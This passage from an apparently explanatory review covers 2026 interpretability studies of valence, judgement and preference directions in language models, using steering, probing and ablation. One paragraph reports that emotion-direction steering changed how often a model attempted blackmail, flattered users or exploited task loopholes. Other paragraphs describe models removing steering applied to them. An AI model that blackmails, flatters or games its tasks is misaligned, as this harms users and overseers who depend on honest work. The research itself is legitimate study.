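| Separate conversations, stay or leave | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Separate conversations, choose where to be sent | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Both visitors in one conversation, stay or leave | 0.88 | 0.80 | not tested |

A ratio of 1 means that the visitor's identity made no difference. The ratios are mostly close to 1, although the model's own visits counted somewhat more when both visitors appeared in one conversation. Steering also had about the same effect on the model's predictions about Sam, a third person who had never been to either zone.

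Berg and Kaiser infer that the model represents the valence as a property of the zone, relevant to anyone who might go there. This weakens the case that the model is acting on a state of its own, but not the case for an evaluative role, because a system needs to evaluate its options to choose between them. However, the model may only have stored the information that a zone is pleasant, as it would after reading a favourable description.

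In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo tools that could apply or remove steering. On turns when it could remove steering, the model removed full-strength negative steering about 35% of the time, half-strength negative steering about 21%, random steering about 7%, and positive steering 4–5%. It rarely applied positive steering to itself, doing so in 13.5% of conversations after full-strength positive steering and 10% after no steering, a difference that chance could easily explain. Unlike the zone experiment, this one didn't hold the text fixed, so the model could have been responding to its own negative replies. Berg and Kaiser say their results leave open whether the models experience anything.

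Other studies from 2026 also found that steering along emotion directions changed more than tone. According to Choi and Weber, Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering along these affected how often the model attempted blackmail, flattered users or exploited loopholes in its tasks. Berg and Kaiser report that Tagliabue and colleagues found a pain-related direction in 25 models. Steering along it affected whether a model pressed a button that removed the steering but worsened its performance on a task.

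### One axis for verdicts and reasons

If valence affects choices, it might also affect judgements of fact. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements of value, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to support or oppose each one. They found the direction along which its activations varied most. In layer 28 of 48, this judgement axis accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdicts.

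The axis extended beyond questions of value. It almost perfectly matched an axis that separated true from false statements about the order of letters, with a correlation of 0.995 between the model's positions on the two. Steering along it also affected whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, and whether it chose words such as "correct" over "incorrect". Steering had no clear effect on choices between neutral words, such as "apple" and "banana".

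Steering changed the model's reasoning as well as its verdicts. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards a wrong answer and asked it to reason first, it often invented a false premise that supported the answer. To justify putting "ice" before "house" in alphabetical order, for example, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". When they asked it to evaluate controversial statements, the direction of steering determined which side it argued for, and its arguments became less sound as the steering got stronger.

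Written reasoning is a poor independent check on a verdict, because one intervention can change both. Steering also changed the verdict when the model answered before explaining itself, so its effect didn't depend entirely on the written reasoning. To measure the direct effect when the model reasons first, an experimenter could supply the same reasoning in every condition, as Berg and Kaiser did with their descriptions, and steer the model only while it processes that text.

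The axis might represent a general evaluation or a tendency to agree. Supporting a proposal and calling a statement true are both ways of agreeing, and "correct" is a word for expressing agreement. The headline results are harder to explain as agreement, since calling a headline negative isn't disagreeing with it. Asking each question in both a positive and a negative wording would help distinguish the two explanations.

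### Adding a state and removing one

Berg and Kaiser added valence to the model's activations, as Lu and colleagues did with their judgement axis. Adding a state, unlike ablating one, lets the experimenter attach it to one option and not the other, vary its sign and strength, and create it when nothing in the text would. Backup components are also less of a problem, because the experimenter doesn't have to remove every copy of a signal to see an effect. But only ablation tests whether the model's ordinary choices depend on the signal.

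The two tests can give very different results for the same direction. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered models two tasks and recorded which one they carried out. They used these choices to calculate how much each model preferred each task, then trained a probe to predict these preferences from the model's activations. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of about 0.87 with the measured preferences.

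The probe's direction seems to represent more than the content of a task. The probe normally scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but it scored them higher when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The scores from a similar probe, trained on another model's encoding of the same text, didn't reverse.

Gilg and colleagues then added this preference direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At the ends of the range they tested, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time and the disfavoured one about 1%. Random directions had no effect. When they instead projected the direction out at every token, 98–99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, even in the layer where steering had worked best.

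The simplest explanation is that other directions also carry information about preferences. After removing the first direction, Gilg and colleagues trained new probes that predicted preferences for similar tasks nearly as well but did not work across topics. A single direction may also be too small a part of the 5,376-dimensional residual stream to matter. Ablating several preference directions together would test both possibilities.

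In the control, projecting out a random direction changed up to about a quarter of Gemma's choices, far more than projecting out the preference direction did. This is surprising because removing a random direction normally changes the activations very little. If a few massive activations account for most of the activation vector's length, even a small fraction of that length could be large compared with the rest of the vector. The random ablation may therefore have done more general damage, and a control matched for the size of the change would be fairer.

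Gilg and colleagues also found signs that Gemma evaluates the tasks before storing a choice. Steering at the task tokens worked mainly in layers 17 to 26. The choice then seemed to reach the marker that ends the user's turn. In layers 25 to 34, copying the activation at that marker from a prompt with the tasks in the opposite order often reversed Gemma's choice. Copying it in every layer reversed about 84% of choices when the tasks were the same, but only 31% when both tasks in the receiving prompt were unrelated to the originals. The marker therefore seems to carry both the position of the chosen task and information about which task it is, much as a brain area that controls eye movements can carry information about a monkey's judgement.

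In Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering along the probe's direction barely affected choices in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks.

Some experiments described as ablations don't remove a direction at all. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested how directions for different kinds of value, including morality, affect a model's ratings. Ordinary ablation gave unreliable results, so the experimenters subtracted twice the projection:

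h' = h − 2(h·d)d

"Double ablation" reverses the signal along d and keeps its size. If h·d is 3, ordinary ablation makes it 0, but double ablation makes it −3. The result therefore shows how the model responds to the opposite signal, as steering does, rather than how it behaves without the signal. The experiment also measured how well the model's ratings matched human or other reference ratings, not what the model chose.

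### Ablating valence and measuring choice

At least one study has both removed a valence direction and measured what a model then did. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models move through a maze described in text. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carried the model to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, the model was told three steps earlier which tile it would land on. The researchers estimated the valence direction by contrasting good outcomes with bad ones.

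Adding this direction to Qwen3-4B at the strength that a bad announcement normally produces changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while random directions of the same length changed at most 1%. A bad announcement itself changed about 41% of the actions before the wind, and a good one about 24%.

They then projected the direction out in one layer and compared the model's actions after good and bad announcements. The difference fell only from 0.313 to 0.303. The ablation changed 8.2% of individual actions, compared with about 0.5% for a random direction, but whether the announcement was good or bad still affected the model's actions almost as much as before. Removing outcome directions in three layers reduced the difference by only 1.8%, an amount that chance could explain.

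This null result doesn't contradict Berg and Kaiser's result. Li and colleagues removed the direction only at the token where the model chose its next move, so later layers could still retrieve the news from the announcement's tokens. Berg and Kaiser's hidden effect depended on this kind of information from earlier tokens. The maze also gave the model no way to avoid the outcome, so the model had less reason to use an evaluation of that outcome when it moved. The announcement may have influenced its moves in other ways, for example by naming a tile on the board.

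The direction also reflects what the model was told beforehand, not only how good the outcome was. In one version, the model was told its score in the same way after the wind, whether or not there had been an announcement. A direction estimated from announced runs distinguished good from bad outcomes with an AUC of 0.83 in other announced runs but only 0.58 in unannounced ones. Swapping a good announcement for a bad one in an otherwise unchanged transcript eliminated the usual difference along the direction, even after the wind had passed. Swapping the report of where the model had landed had little effect.

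Training made the model's choices depend more on a valence-related direction. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mazes with reinforcement learning and repeated the tests. The direction now predicted future reward much better, and removing it in three layers reduced the difference between actions after good and bad news by 19%. Removing random directions at matched doses had a smaller effect. This is the clearest evidence so far that ablating a valence-related direction can weaken the effect of good and bad news on choice, although it comes from a single training run. The ablation experiments measured only actions, so they don't show whether the model could still distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.
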